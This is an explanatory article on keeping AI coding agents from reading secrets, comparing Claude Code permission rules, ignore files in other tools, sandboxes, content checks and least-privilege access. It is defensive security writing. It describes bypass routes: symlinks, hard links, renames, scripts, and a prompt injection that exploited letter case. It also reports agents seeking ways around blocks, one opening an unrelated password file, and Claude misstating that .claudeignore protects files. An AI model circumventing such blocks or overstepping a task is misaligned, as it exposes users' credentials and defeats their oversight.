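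| `Read(//**/.env)` | The top of the file system | Any `.env` on the computer |
| `Read(/secrets/**)` in the project's settings | The project folder | Everything in `/home/ana/shop/secrets` |
| `Read(/secrets/**)` in Ana's user settings | The folder with those settings | Everything in `/home/ana/.claude/secrets` |

The single slash is the easiest of these to get wrong, because on Linux and macOS it normally means the top of the file system. If Ana put `Read(/home/ana/.aws/**)` in her user settings, Claude Code would apply it to `/home/ana/.claude/home/ana/.aws`, a folder that does not exist, and her cloud credentials would stay readable. She needs either `Read(//home/ana/.aws/**)` or `Read(~/.aws/**)`.

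The same pattern can match at different depths in deny rules and allow rules. A bare file name such as `.env` matches at any depth below the anchor. The pattern `secrets/**` also matches at any depth in a deny rule, so it covers a nested copy such as `shop/old/secrets`. In an allow rule, it matches only the `secrets` folder directly inside the current one. This is sensible because a mistake then usually leads to an unnecessary refusal or question instead of a leak.

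### Deny before ask before allow

Claude Code keeps three lists of rules. A deny rule blocks a request, an ask rule requires the user's approval, and an allow rule lets the request proceed without approval. Anthropic explains that Claude Code checks the lists in that order and stops at the first match, so a narrower rule doesn't override a broader one in an earlier list. If Ana denies `Read(config/**)` and allows `Read(config/public.yaml)`, the public file stays blocked.

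Claude Code's sandbox, which restricts shell commands, uses the opposite order for its read settings. According to the University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing*, a path stays readable if the sandbox settings both allow and deny reading it. Copying a broad denial and a narrow exception from one system to the other would therefore change whether the exception takes effect.

Permission rules can come from the user, the project or the user's organisation, and Claude Code combines them. A deny rule from any of these sources overrides an allow rule from any other. When a user downloads a stranger's project that contains its own settings, Claude Code applies the project's deny rules immediately, since they can only restrict the agent, but doesn't apply its allow rules until the user says they trust the folder.

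Mods, which are add-ons that can answer permission checks, are an exception. A mod that Ana installs can approve a request even if a deny rule refuses it. By default, it cannot override the rule if her organisation manages the computer's settings or if she is using a Team or Enterprise login.

Claude Code also treats deny and allow rules differently when a request goes through a symbolic link. Let q be the requested path, r the resolved path, D the set of paths that match a deny rule, and A the set that match an allow rule:

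- A deny rule applies if q ∈ D or r ∈ D.
- An allow rule applies only if q ∈ A and r ∈ A.

A deny rule therefore still blocks a forbidden file when a link gives it a harmless name, and permission to read a folder does not extend to files elsewhere that are linked from it. Claude Code has handled links incorrectly at least twice. OSV's *Claude Code permission deny bypass through symlink* (2025) describes one flaw that let the agent read a denied file through a link, and NVD's *CVE-2026-25724 Detail* describes another, which Anthropic fixed in version 2.1.7.

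Ask rules are a possible compromise for a file like `.env`, which a developer may sometimes want the agent to debug. They prompt the user even in auto mode, where a classifier reviews most actions in the user's place. But if Ana puts `Read(.env)` on the ask list, Claude Code prompts her only before searching that file specifically, not before searching the whole project, even if that search returns a line from the file. For a file containing live passwords, a deny rule is safer.

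### Seven requests in one project

Ana has two deny rules, `Read(.env)` and `Read(~/.ssh/**)`, and no ask or allow rules. While working on the shop, the agent uses its file-reading tool to request seven paths, which all lead to secrets.

| Requested path | Secret | Matching rule | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `/home/ana/shop/.env` | Test database password | `Read(.env)` | Refused |
| `/home/ana/shop/config/prod.yaml` | Live database password | None | Opened |
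| `/home/ana/shop/logs/debug.log` | Payment token printed by the program | None | Opened |
| `/home/ana/.env` | Keys Ana uses in several projects | None | Depends on the mode |
| `/home/ana/.ssh/id_ed25519` | SSH key | `Read(~/.ssh/**)` | Refused |
| `/home/ana/.aws/credentials` | Cloud login | None | Depends on the mode |
| `/home/ana/shop/deploy-key`, a link to the SSH key | SSH key | `Read(~/.ssh/**)` | Refused |

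The rules block three of the seven. The link's requested path matches neither rule, but its resolved path is in `~/.ssh`, and one match is enough to block it. If Ana had linked to the AWS credentials instead, neither path would have matched a rule.

The configuration file and the log are in the folder where the agent started, and Claude Code reads ordinary files there without asking for permission. The password in the configuration file is more valuable than the one in the `.env` file that Ana blocked.

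`Read(.env)` applies only to `shop` and the folders below it, so it does not block the other `.env`, which is in the parent folder. `Read(//**/.env)` would block both files and any other `.env` on the computer.

If no rule matches a file outside `shop`, the permission mode determines whether Claude Code can read it without the user's approval. In Manual mode, its file tools need approval to read `/home/ana/.env` or the AWS credentials, but in auto mode they don't. Anthropic says auto mode has been the usual starting mode for interactive terminal sessions since version 2.1.283. With the usual settings, Ana's agent could read four of the seven secrets without her approval.

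The same two rules can produce a different result in an unattended run. In version 2.1.302 and later, scripted runs use Manual mode by default. If nothing has been set up to approve requests, Claude Code denies those that need approval, so it should not open either file outside `shop`.

The three refusals apply in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts. Ana could also turn on a setting that makes the file tools refuse everything outside the working folder in every mode. That would protect `/home/ana/.env` and the AWS credentials, but the model could still read the live database password and the payment token.

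### What happens to `.env.example`

Ana's project also contains `.env.example`, a template that lists setting names without their values. Her rule lets the agent read it because the pattern `.env` has no wildcard and matches only that exact name. For the same reason, the rule would not block `.env.local` or `.env.production`, which may contain real passwords.

Anthropic's example settings include a second rule, `Read(./.env.*)`, for files like these. The rule also matches `.env.example`, so it blocks the template too. The agent then can't look up setting names in the template. It also can't add a new setting there, because a Read deny rule blocks Claude Code's main editing tools from changing the file.

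Ana can make an exception with a pattern that starts with `!`. If she lists `Read(.env.*)` and then `Read(!.env.example)`, Claude Code blocks the variants but leaves the template readable. An exception only affects rules listed before it.

An exception in the project's settings doesn't cancel a rule in the organisation's settings. An exception also can't restore access to part of a folder that another rule blocks completely. For example, adding `Read(!secrets/public/**)` after `Read(secrets/**)` changes nothing.

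A sample block list from Amazon's coding tool Kiro includes `.env`, `.env.local` and `.env.production` as separate patterns, followed by an exception for `.env.example`. The exception has no effect on those three patterns, since none of them matches `.env.example`. It would become useful if someone replaced them with `.env*`, which does match that file.

The broad pattern with an exception is probably the better choice for Ana, because it will already cover `.env.staging` if a colleague adds that file later. If the pattern also blocks a harmless file, Ana will notice when the agent gets an error, but nothing would alert her to a secret that her rules had missed.

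### Three meanings of "ignore"

Software can "ignore" a file in three ways, and only one prevents an agent from opening it. Many developers already have `.env` in a `.gitignore` file and may mistakenly expect that to keep an agent from reading it.

| Meaning | Example | Does the file appear in the agent's listings? | Can the agent's file tool open it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept out of version control | `.gitignore`, as Git uses it | Yes | Yes |
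| Hidden from listings | `.gitignore`, as Docker's file tools use it | No | Yes |
| Reading refused | Docker's `.agentsignore` | No | No |

Docker's software respects `.gitignore` by default, but only when it lists or searches files. If the model already knows a file's path, perhaps because the code mentions it, the reading tool still opens the file. Docker considers this reasonable for files generated during a build, which clutter a listing but are not secret.

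The `.agentsignore` file is for patterns that match secret files. Docker's file tools leave matching files out of listings and searches, and block attempts to read, write, edit or create them. Once `.agentsignore` contains a pattern, the tools also hide `.agentsignore`.

Docker's patterns are relative to the folder containing the `.agentsignore` file, and the software uses the nearest such file at or above the working folder. If Ana put one in `/home/ana` with the line `.env`, it should block both of her `.env` files, even when the agent starts in `shop`. But if `shop` had its own `.agentsignore`, the software would use that one, and `/home/ana/.env` would no longer be blocked.

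Claude Code does not support an ignore file of this kind, although Claude has told users otherwise. The Register's *Claude Code ignores ignore rules meant to block secrets* (2026) reports that Claude, when asked how to stop it from reading `.env`, recommended a `.claudeignore` file and said that Claude Code would refuse to read anything listed there.

The Register tested whether `.claudeignore` blocks file reads in Claude Code version 2.1.12. It created a `.env` file with sample secrets, added `.env` and `.env.*` to `.claudeignore`, and asked Claude to read the file, which it did. Claude also read a `.env` file listed in `.gitignore`, then warned the user to make sure the file was listed there. Claude Code had a setting, on by default, for respecting `.gitignore`, but judging by its name, the setting applies to the file picker.

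Only a deny rule in the project's `settings.json` file worked. Claude then reported that the permission settings had blocked `.env`. One successful read proves that `.claudeignore` gave no protection in that version, but one refusal is weaker evidence that deny rules work, because the test used a direct request and didn't try other ways to reach the file.

Anthropic did not respond to The Register's request for comment. It now says in its documentation that `.claudeignore` has no effect and tells users to move its entries into Read deny rules.

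### Which tools each list covers

Two products may accept the same pattern but apply it to different tools. In the code editor Cursor, a `.cursorignore` file blocks the agent's access to the files it lists, but Cursor's *Ignore files* warns that terminal commands and MCP tools may still read them. A reply in the Cursor forum thread *cursorignore ignored for command prompt functions* lists the features that `.cursorignore` does cover.

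JetBrains' coding agent, Junie, asks for explicit approval before it views or edits a listed file, according to JetBrains' *aiignore*. This works more like Claude Code's ask rules than its deny rules. Google's Gemini Code Assist can use either `.aiexclude` or `.gitignore` to keep files out of the model's context, according to Google Cloud.

| Mechanism | What happens to a listed file | What it covers |
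|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's Read deny rules | Refused | Built-in tools for reading, searching and most editing; `@` mentions of files; recognised shell commands such as `cat`. Scripts that open files themselves are not covered. |
| Docker's `.agentsignore` | Hidden and refused | Built-in tools for listing, searching, reading and writing. Shell commands are not covered. |
| Cursor's `.cursorignore` | Refused | The agent's file access, code completion, inline editing and `@` mentions. Terminal commands and MCP tools may still read the file. |
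| Junie's `.aiignore` | Needs the user's approval | Viewing and editing by the agent |
| Gemini Code Assist's `.aiexclude` | Left out of the context | Code generation, completion, transformation and chat |

Claude Code goes further than Docker's list by applying Read rules to some shell commands, though Anthropic says it applies them to Claude Code's own search tools only on a best-effort basis. To stop Grep, the text-search tool, from searching a folder, the user has to write a Read rule such as `Read(secrets/**)`. Claude Code also accepts `Grep(secrets/**)`, but that rule doesn't block the search.

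Cursor's coverage is less clear because its help page and forum disagree. The help page says that Cursor ignores `.env` by default and keeps files listed in `.gitignore` out of the AI's context. But a reply in *Cursor does not ignore files in .gitignore* says that the default ignore list and `.gitignore` affect only indexing, the process that prepares files for search, and that the agent can still open the listed files. Cursor may have changed its behaviour between the two statements. Listing files that contain secrets in `.cursorignore` is safer either way, since both sources say that it blocks the agent's file access.

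Even that file may not have covered every built-in tool. In *cursorignore blocks file read and bash commands, but not the Grep tool*, a user of a February 2026 version reported that text searches could still read listed files and that Cursor blocked terminal commands only some of the time. Cursor also has a similarly named file, `.cursorindexingignore`, which only keeps files out of the index, according to a reply in *cursorindexingignore or .cursorindexignore*, so listing `.env` there does not block access to it.

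A team that uses several agents may need a separate list for each. *Agent Ignore Files*, by s-celles, gives `.geminiignore` as the file for Gemini CLI and warns that switching agents can expose secrets if the new agent's list is missing. The patterns are easy to copy because most of these files use `.gitignore` syntax, but the copied list may cover fewer tools than the original.

### Rules for the harness and instructions for the model

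Ana could also write "never read `.env`" in `CLAUDE.md`, but like any prompt, this affects only what the model tries to do, not what Claude Code allows. Instructions can still be useful alongside a deny rule. Ana could tell the model to look in `.env.example` for the names of settings, so that it doesn't try to open `.env` and fail. She could also tell it to avoid any file that seems to contain customer data, which a path pattern cannot express.

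Auto mode has a third kind of written rule, in which users can describe in ordinary sentences what the classifier should block, such as a particular deployment command. The classifier is separate from the model doing the work, so these rules give more protection than a line in `CLAUDE.md`. But they depend on the classifier's judgement, and the classifier does not review every action, so a rule about `.env` can't prevent a read that it does not review.

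Ana can write a hook, a program that Claude Code runs before each tool call. A hook is more flexible than a pattern but doesn't rely on a model's judgement. For example, it could block access to any file whose first line contains "confidential". A hook can block a request that an allow rule would permit, but it can't override a deny rule.

Ana can test her setup by putting a fake password in each of the seven places and asking the agent to read it. If the password appears, nothing blocked that request. If the agent refuses, she can check the session transcript to see whether the model requested the file and Claude Code blocked the request. The model may instead have declined without requesting the file, and it might not decline next time.

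## What does blocking by path pattern miss?

Ana's two deny rules blocked three of her seven secrets, and in auto mode the agent could read the other four without asking her. Claude Code applied both rules correctly, so the gaps come from what the rules cover and where her program puts its secrets. Even a complete list of deny rules can fail, because a file can have more than one name, a program can open it undetected by the harness, and the code that checks the rules may be faulty or missing.

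### Files that nobody listed

A blocklist protects only the files its author thought of. Three of Ana's four unblocked secrets are in files her rules do not cover. She considered `config/prod.yaml` ordinary configuration, she forgot the file that holds her cloud login, and her rule for `.env` does not apply to the `.env` file in her home folder.

Even a careful list of blocked paths goes out of date when a team adopts new tools, such as MCP servers. *Agent Authenticator* cites a survey of public GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid.

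People also keep passwords in files whose names are not on any standard list. *PrivacyPeek* (2026), which tests what information agents collect while they work, describes an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 that had to email a project update to a colleague. The task covered only the user's mailbox, but the agent also opened a file called `private_server_information_and_passwords.json` and obtained an administrator password. According to *PrivacyPeek*, it did this only because of the file's name. A name that would warn a person away may therefore sometimes lead a model to open the file.

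Building the list from a search is safer than building it from memory. Ana could run a secret scanner over her project and home folder, add a rule for each file it flags, and repeat the scan whenever she starts using a new service. Scanners miss many ordinary-looking passwords, so she should also check where each of her tools stores its login. Three more rules, `Read(config/prod.yaml)`, `Read(//**/.env)` and `Read(~/.aws/**)`, would cover the three files she missed.

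### The same file under another name

A pattern matches a path, but a file can move or have several paths. Joshi warns in card P3, on sandboxes, that a rule "describes paths, not files". The card is one of the 30 "decision cards" that make up most of his paper, each of which sets out one choice in the design of a harness and a requirement that a builder can test.

Claude Code resolves symbolic links, but this does not catch hard links. A hard link is a second name for the same file and doesn't point to the first name, so there is nothing to resolve. If Ana's SSH key had a hard link inside `shop`, the requested path and the resolved path would both be in `shop`, and her rule for `~/.ssh` would match neither.

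Renaming or moving a file can also get it past a path rule. If a rule forbids reading a login file but lets commands move it, the file can end up in an ordinary folder where the rule no longer applies. Renaming a parent folder has the same effect on every file inside it.

Windows and macOS normally treat `Secret.env` and `secret.env` as the same file. A case-sensitive checker treats them as different, so a rule that blocks one name does not block the other. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists a report in which a prompt injection used this kind of mismatch to change protected configuration files in Cursor's command-line tool, which let the attacker run code.

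Comparing names the same way the file system does fixes the letter-case problem. For renaming, card P3 requires that a sandbox that blocks access to a path also stop commands from creating, renaming or removing that path and its parent folders, even if the path does not exist yet. In Joshi's harness, the sandbox added only tens of milliseconds to each command, and a long list of rules added about 14 milliseconds more.

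A careless fix can create a new gap, because a harness that follows a link while building its list of permitted folders may add the link's target to the list. Card P3 therefore also forbids link targets in allow rules. Joshi marks all three parts of the card as believed rather than tested. Existing hard links remain a gap, but an operating system usually records how many hard links a file has, so a harness could at least warn the user when a protected file has more than one.

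### Programs that the checker does not inspect

Claude Code's Read deny rules cover its file tools and the shell commands it recognises, but not a script that opens a file itself. An exercise in the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* demonstrates this with a fake secret in `.env`, a deny rule for that file and the sandbox turned off. Claude Code refuses to open the file with its own tool or a simple shell command. However, when Claude asks to run a script that opens the file, the approval request shows the script's name but not `.env`. If the user approves, the script prints the secret.

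With the sandbox on, the same script fails. Claude Code adds the paths in its Read deny rules to the sandbox's list of blocked paths, and the operating system then blocks every program in the sandbox from reading them. This is the main fix, but some programs run outside the sandbox or have a legitimate reason to open the file.

*The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* shows how much path-pattern blocking leaves exposed in a setup meant to let a compiler read a research group's private code but keep the agent from reading it.

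| What stops the route | Number of routes |
|---|---|
| Permission rules and sandbox | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

In all five uncovered routes, a permitted program reads the file and passes its contents to the agent. The program may be an MCP server, a hook, a build script, the version-control tool, or the compiler in a mode that prints its input. These routes need separate fixes, such as limiting which folders an MCP server can read and preventing the agent from editing hooks and build scripts. The author inferred most of the classifications from documentation and saw only two of the fifteen routes refused in practice, so the table is more useful for finding possible gaps than for estimating how often secrets leak.

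Adding commands to a blocklist is a poor substitute for a sandbox. Chen and Lin (2026), in *One Goal, Many Commands*, found that between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 public command blocklists did not fully block what they were meant to block. In the compiler project, four revisions over five weeks expanded the list from 14 rules to 586, but the number of protected locations stayed at two.

Path rules can also fail when nobody is attacking. jankovd's *Claude Code can read your plaintext secrets* describes a developer who had denied access to a folder of deployment secrets, but a text search still printed their values. According to the developer, the rules applied only to Claude Code's Read tool. One rule also missed the values because it covered everything inside a folder called `secrets`, and they were in a file with that name.

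An agent that is refused access may try another method. Freitag, a developer and security practitioner who tested Claude Code in August and October 2025, noticed that when he blocked one way of creating a file, Claude tried another. In the Cursor forum thread *Security/Privacy issue*, a user reported that a Gemini model recognised that a file was in `.cursorignore` and then looked for a way around the block. Cursor called this "a known limitation", because the ignore file cannot block terminal commands.

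The agent was presumably just trying to finish its task in these cases, but it can still expose the secret as an attack would. Joshi recommends including in the refusal message which rule or person blocked the action and, for strict rules, an instruction not to work around the block. He does not know whether models obey such messages, so they can only supplement a sandbox.

### Copies in other places

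Ana's fourth unblocked secret is the payment token in `logs/debug.log`. Her program needed the token and printed it to the log while she was debugging. Even if she blocks the file where the token belongs, the model can still read the copy in the log.

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, reports an accident of this kind in an experiment on agent security. The test program left keys for four AI companies in every agent's environment variables, although most agents needed only one. In one run, an agent listed its environment variables and printed all four keys, which no rule about files could have prevented.

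Backup copies are easier to predict, and Joshi suggests testing a harness against at least 50 variations of a protected file's name. But it is better to stop making copies than to list them. Ana should stop the program from printing the token, delete the log, and rotate the token. If she blocks the whole `logs` folder instead, the agent loses the information it needs to find faults in the shop.

### Checkers that are absent, faulty or changed

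A well-written rule has no effect if no program enforces it, as The Register found with `.claudeignore`. The problem is harder to notice when a product enforces the rule in only some features. GitHub lets organisations exclude named files from Copilot's code completions and chat, but *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* quotes GitHub's statement that Copilot's command-line tool and its agent mode in code editors do not support these exclusions. A company that set up exclusions before its developers started using agents could easily assume that they apply to agents too.

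Gemini Code Assist has a similar limit. Google's *Exclude files from Gemini Code Assist use* explains that the tool uses only the `.gitignore` in the main project folder and disregards any in subfolders. A developer whose secrets are listed in a subfolder's `.gitignore` would need to copy those entries to the main one.

A checker can also have bugs. For example, a symbolic-link flaw affected Claude Code's deny rules up to version 1.0.119. Updates usually fix such bugs, but they can also change what a rule covers. When Freitag tested version 1.0.85, a command for comparing two files could print a blocked `.env` without his approval. In version 2.0.22, Claude Code asked for his approval first. He also found that a Read deny rule did not stop Claude from writing to the file, but such a rule now blocks Claude Code's main editing tools too.

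These changes made users safer, but a later change might not. A team can guard against this by installing security updates and repeating the fake-password test after each one. A team that relies on several products needs to test each of them, because a pass in one doesn't show that another would pass.

A developer can write down the correct requirement and still build software that doesn't meet it. Joshi's card P4 requires hiding the standard login folders from every tool, but his own harness, Crewroom, does not do this. When he checked Crewroom against his 30-item checklist, it met eleven items and failed fourteen. He did not test the other five, which included card P3.

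He gives only the verdict for P4 and does not describe the fault. According to the card, a sandbox that restricts only the commands a harness starts may not cover the harness's own file tools, but he does not say whether this happened in Crewroom. One counterexample was enough to fail an item, so the fault may be small. He was also the only person who scored the harness, but he had no obvious reason to invent a failure in his own product, and he knew the requirement better than most builders would.

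### How small gaps add up

Suppose a project has n files that contain secrets, and the blocklist covers each one with probability p. If these chances are independent, the probability that the list covers every file is:

P = pⁿ

If a blocklist has an independent 90% chance of covering each of ten sensitive files, it has about a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of covering all ten. Nearly two in three such lists would leave at least one file open, even though each file seems well protected on its own.

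| Files with secrets | All covered, at 90% per file | All covered, at 99% per file |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 20 | 12% | 82% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |

The 90% figure is hypothetical, and independence is only an assumption. In practice, one decision often affects several files. A developer who remembers `.env` will probably remember `.env.production`, and one pattern may cover both. But someone who has never thought about cloud logins will miss all the files that contain them.

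The compiler project's list protected a folder and a single file, and the script that generated the rules kept a separate list of commands for each. Fifteen commands on the folder's list were missing from the file's list, so one oversight left fifteen gaps. These gaps involved commands rather than files, but forgetting a whole group of files can also leave many gaps at once. The author now generates all the rules from one inventory of protected locations.

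If each of the ten files has a 90% chance of being covered, a list misses one file on average, whether or not the chances are independent. The chance that a list covers all ten can be anywhere from 0% to 90%. It is 0% if every list misses exactly one file, and 90% if the ten files are always covered or missed together. If the chances are independent, it is 35%.

A gap in the list matters more when an attacker is directing the agent than when the agent opens files by accident. An agent that opens files by accident may never open the one Ana missed, and if it is equally likely to open any sensitive file, a list that covers nine out of ten still prevents most of the harm. But an attacker can tell the agent to try every usual location, and may need only one unblocked file.

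### Blocking too much

The obvious response to these gaps is to write broader rules, but broad rules also block files that people need. Joshi describes a change to his harness that hid credential files from the agent by location and by name. It passed a security review. A second review, which tried ordinary work, found three problems:

- An agent working in a subfolder could not read the environment file in the main project folder.
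- The harness refused access to a package-registry settings file that belonged to the project.
- Projects stored inside a hidden or synchronised folder lost access to their own environment files.

The security review had checked only whether the change blocked what it was supposed to block. Joshi now recommends that the builder run a fixed set of ordinary tasks before and after every security change and compare the harness's decisions.

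Because of such costs, he leaves it to each builder whether the agent can read a project's own secret files.

The sandbox can also disrupt Ana's ordinary work. It blocks every program inside it from reading `.env`, including the shop itself. If the shop loads its test database password from that file, the tests fail whenever the agent runs them. She wants the shop, but not the agent, to read the file, but a path rule names only the file and can't distinguish between the two. In the compiler project, the author could make the build work only by exempting its commands, and the agent could then use those commands to print the protected code.

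A refusal may also stop work that has nothing to do with the protected file. The compiler project had 64 refused commands over seven weeks. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands, and the harness refused the whole chain because of one. Only four refusals mainly concerned a protected file, and none interrupted ordinary work on those files. Most of the disruption came from rules against deleting files and leaving a permitted area. This is one person's project, and the count leaves out refusals by the built-in file tools, so path rules might cause more trouble elsewhere.

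A faulty checker can block everything. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists a report that Cursor's file tools stayed blocked after the user had emptied or deleted the ignore file, so correcting the patterns in that file would not have restored access.

If the protection stops people from getting their work done, they may remove it. They can delete the rule, choose a mode that asks fewer questions, or paste the password into the chat, which exposes it more directly than reading the file would have. Joshi reports one occasion when approval requests for harmless actions pushed someone towards the most permissive mode. Claude Code ran some commands without asking Freitag for approval. He found that he could prevent this by requiring approval for all of them, but thought this would make real work difficult.

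Users also learn to approve requests without reading them. Claude Code's users accept 93% of requests, according to a figure that Chen and Lin cite. That alone does not prove carelessness, because most requests are probably harmless. The study in which only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command is stronger evidence.

A few narrow deny rules may therefore protect more than a long list of ask rules. If Ana gets tired of approval requests and switches them off, Claude Code will still enforce her deny rule for `~/.ssh`, but she will no longer get a chance to stop it from reading her cloud login.

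### Matching contents instead of paths

A file's contents matter more than its location. A harness that checked contents could catch the password in `prod.yaml` and the token in `debug.log` without a rule for either file, and it would catch a renamed copy too.

Developers often want rules about what a file contains. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, collected security instructions from 481 public `CLAUDE.md` files and found that Claude Code had a built-in control to enforce only about 4–16% of them, depending on how closely the control had to match the instruction. The enforceable instructions included a ban on running a certain command. No built-in control could enforce "Never commit secrets or tokens", because these controls match commands and paths but do not check a commit's contents for secrets. Enforcing that rule takes an extra program, such as a secret scanner or a hook.

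Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested a content check on an agent's outgoing messages. The check compared each message with the lines of the sensitive files and refused any message that contained one of those lines in full. In some tasks, the agent had to upload a report to an approved service and was given hidden instructions to include a secret. The agent could read the secret, so the check could prevent exfiltration but not exposure.

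A sandbox with no network access prevented every observed attack, but harmless tasks succeeded in only 6 of 8 runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another. The content check let all the harmless tasks succeed, but two attacks in the larger set got past it because the agent sent the secret value without the setting name that preceded it on the line. Matching the value alone would have caught both attacks, but not encoded secrets, which got past the content check in a separate test.

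Singh and Srinivasa also tried a much stricter check that accepted only a report with exactly the expected text. It stopped the theft in both attack runs, but it also rejected both harmless reports because their formatting differed slightly. When they changed the check to ignore these differences, it accepted the harmless reports and still rejected the attacks. These results come from one model and a handful of runs, so they show that the problems exist but not how common they are.

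A content check needs either a description of what secrets look like or a list of the actual values. Descriptions miss passwords that look like ordinary words. A list of values is more precise, but someone has to keep it complete, just like a list of paths. It can also block harmless text when a password is a common word. If Ana's test password were "sunshine", the check might refuse a product description containing that word. Some private files, such as a list of customers' names and addresses, contain no credentials, and a path rule handles those more easily.

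Checking contents can catch leaks that path rules miss, because any program's output must pass through the harness before it reaches the model. A check at that point could remove a known password from a script's output, even if no path rule matched when the script read the file. It would still miss an encoded password, and it could not stop a script from sending the password elsewhere directly.

Path rules and content checks therefore work best together. Path rules stop the agent from opening files known to be sensitive, and content checks catch some of the secrets in unexpected places.

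### What path patterns are good for

A path pattern takes one line to write, a colleague can understand it without knowing much about security, and it gives the same result every time. With Docker's agent software, a user only has to put an `.agentsignore` file in the project. Docker calls this a "strong default" that keeps sensitive files out of the agent's view, but says it is not a boundary against an agent that is actively trying to reach them.

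Patterns are also easy to manage centrally. A company can put Claude Code's deny rules in a managed settings file on every developer's computer. Personal and project settings can't override these rules. Freitag advises requiring administrator rights to change the file, so that malware running under the developer's account can't remove them.

A deny rule also acts before the model receives anything, while a scanner that checks a tool's output may only be able to report the exposure afterwards.

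The most common accidental read is probably an agent opening a well-known secrets file with its own file tool, and a path pattern blocks that well. In the NordLayer case, a deny rule on the environment file could have stopped the ten reads that exposed production passwords, if someone had first moved the GitLab token to another file.

No controlled study seems to have measured how much path patterns reduce exposure. Dhuri's experiment is the closest, but it tested a file of written rules and a filter on network requests, not rules about reading files. Three coding agents worked on tasks that gave them a reason to do something forbidden, such as using a service address marked as off limits. In 90 steps with the filter on, the agents attempted a forbidden action five times, three without the written rules and two with them, and the filter blocked all five attempts.

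The experiment supports enforcing a rule outside the model, but five attempts are too few to show whether the written rules changed anything. All five also came from the same agent, OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. A mistake in the test script left the network request filter on in the runs both with and without the written rules, so Dhuri could not measure what those agents would have done without the filter.

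Researchers could test path patterns by putting fake secrets in ordinary projects and giving the same agents the same tasks with and without deny rules. They would count both the fake secrets in the transcripts and the completed tasks, since a rule that stops all work would also stop all leaks. If agents opened secret files as rarely as they overstepped in Dhuri's experiment, about 180 runs without rules would produce only ten such reads, so the study would need several hundred runs to give a useful answer.

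## What does least-privilege access stop that a blocklist does not?

Least-privilege access keeps an agent away from secrets that nobody thought to put on a blocklist. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) includes least privilege among its eight design principles, which means that every program and every user should work with the smallest set of privileges needed to finish the job. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also makes misuse easier to investigate, because fewer programs could have caused it.

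Another of their principles, "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion", determines what happens to a file that no rule mentions. They credit it to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. A blocklist works by exclusion and leaves such a file open, whereas an allowlist works by permission and keeps it closed.

An allowlist provides least privilege only if the area it permits is small. A single rule that lets an agent read the whole disk is an allowlist, but it protects nothing.

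### How each design fails

In a large system, people won't think carefully about some files. As with Ana's patterns, a secret they forget to add to a blocklist causes no error. With least-privilege access, if they forget to permit a file the agent needs, the agent gets an error and someone can fix the list.

Let S be the set of files containing secrets and N the set of files the task needs. With a blocklist B or an allowlist A:

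- The blocklist leaves the secrets in S \ B readable, which are those that nobody listed.
- The allowlist leaves the secrets in S ∩ A readable, which are those inside the permitted area. It also stops any work that depends on N \ A, the needed files that nobody permitted.

Suppose Ana installs a new cloud tool that saves its login in her home folder. With a blocklist, the agent can read the login until she adds a rule for it. An allowlist that contains only her project folder blocks access to the login from the start.

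An allowlist can't protect a secret file that the task requires, because the agent has to read it. In practice, an allowlist also permits many files the task doesn't need, since permitting a folder is much easier than listing each needed file. Any secret in those extra files is exposed unnecessarily.

### What can enforce the limit

Saltzer and Schroeder also wanted the system to check every access to every object. A harness's check on its own file tools does not cover file access by scripts, but there are several ways for the operating system to check that access.

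Ana could create a separate user account for the agent, give it access to `shop`, and run the whole harness under it. The operating system would then apply that account's permissions to the harness's file tools, its scripts and any MCP servers it starts. The agent could still read files that are open to every account. On some Linux systems, these include many files in a new user's home folder, so Ana should check her own folder's permissions. A separate account does not by itself restrict network access.

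Programs in a container can access a host folder only if someone mounts it there. If Ana mounts only `shop`, her SSH folder does not exist in the container, and the link called `deploy-key` is broken there. The container shares the host's kernel, so a kernel flaw could let a program escape. She should avoid mounting Docker's socket, which programs use to control Docker. Anthropic warns that access to the socket effectively gives access to the host.

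**A virtual machine** has its own kernel, which makes escape harder, but it needs more memory and setup. It protects only what the user has not shared with it, as the Cowork escape showed.

In a **process sandbox**, the program runs on the ordinary system, but the operating system limits what it can reach. On macOS, Seatbelt applies a profile of rules to a process. On Linux, bubblewrap starts a process with its own view of the file system, where some folders can be read-only or absent. Landlock, a feature of the Linux kernel, lets a process give up access it does not need, and the limits also apply to any process it then starts.

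A process sandbox needs less setup than a container, but it confines only the programs that run inside it. In Huang and colleagues' tests, sandboxes of this general type stopped leaks from file tools whose own checks had failed.

### Claude Code's sandbox

Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, according to Anthropic's October 2026 documentation. A user can turn it on with the `/sandbox` command or in a settings file. It uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. On Windows, it works only inside WSL2, the Linux subsystem.

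The sandbox may fail to start because a package is missing or because the default security policy on Ubuntu 24.04 and later keeps bubblewrap from working. Claude Code then runs commands without the sandbox. Users who depend on it should turn on `failIfUnavailable`, which makes Claude Code exit instead.

By default, the sandbox restricts reading with a blocklist, so a command can read almost the whole computer. It restricts writing with an allowlist, which contains only the working folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added.

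The sandbox covers shell commands and the processes they start. Claude Code's file tools, web tools, hooks and local MCP servers run outside it. If Ana blocks `~/.aws` only in the sandbox settings, a script cannot read her cloud login, but the file-reading tool may still read it. A Read deny rule is better because Claude Code applies it to both the script and the file-reading tool.

Ana can narrow what the agent reads in three ways:

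- She can use `denyRead` to block her home folder for commands, then reopen the project with `allowRead`. The file tools need separate rules.
- She can turn on `blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories`, the setting mentioned earlier that keeps the file tools inside the working folder. With the sandbox on, it also closes her home folder and other places that hold user files to commands. Anthropic says that no allow rule lets the file tools past this block, so if she needs another folder, she has to add it as a working directory.
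- She can run the whole Claude Code process in a container or virtual machine, which also confines its hooks and local MCP servers.

The second option is probably the best start for Ana, since one setting covers both routes. The third is better if she uses MCP servers she does not fully trust.

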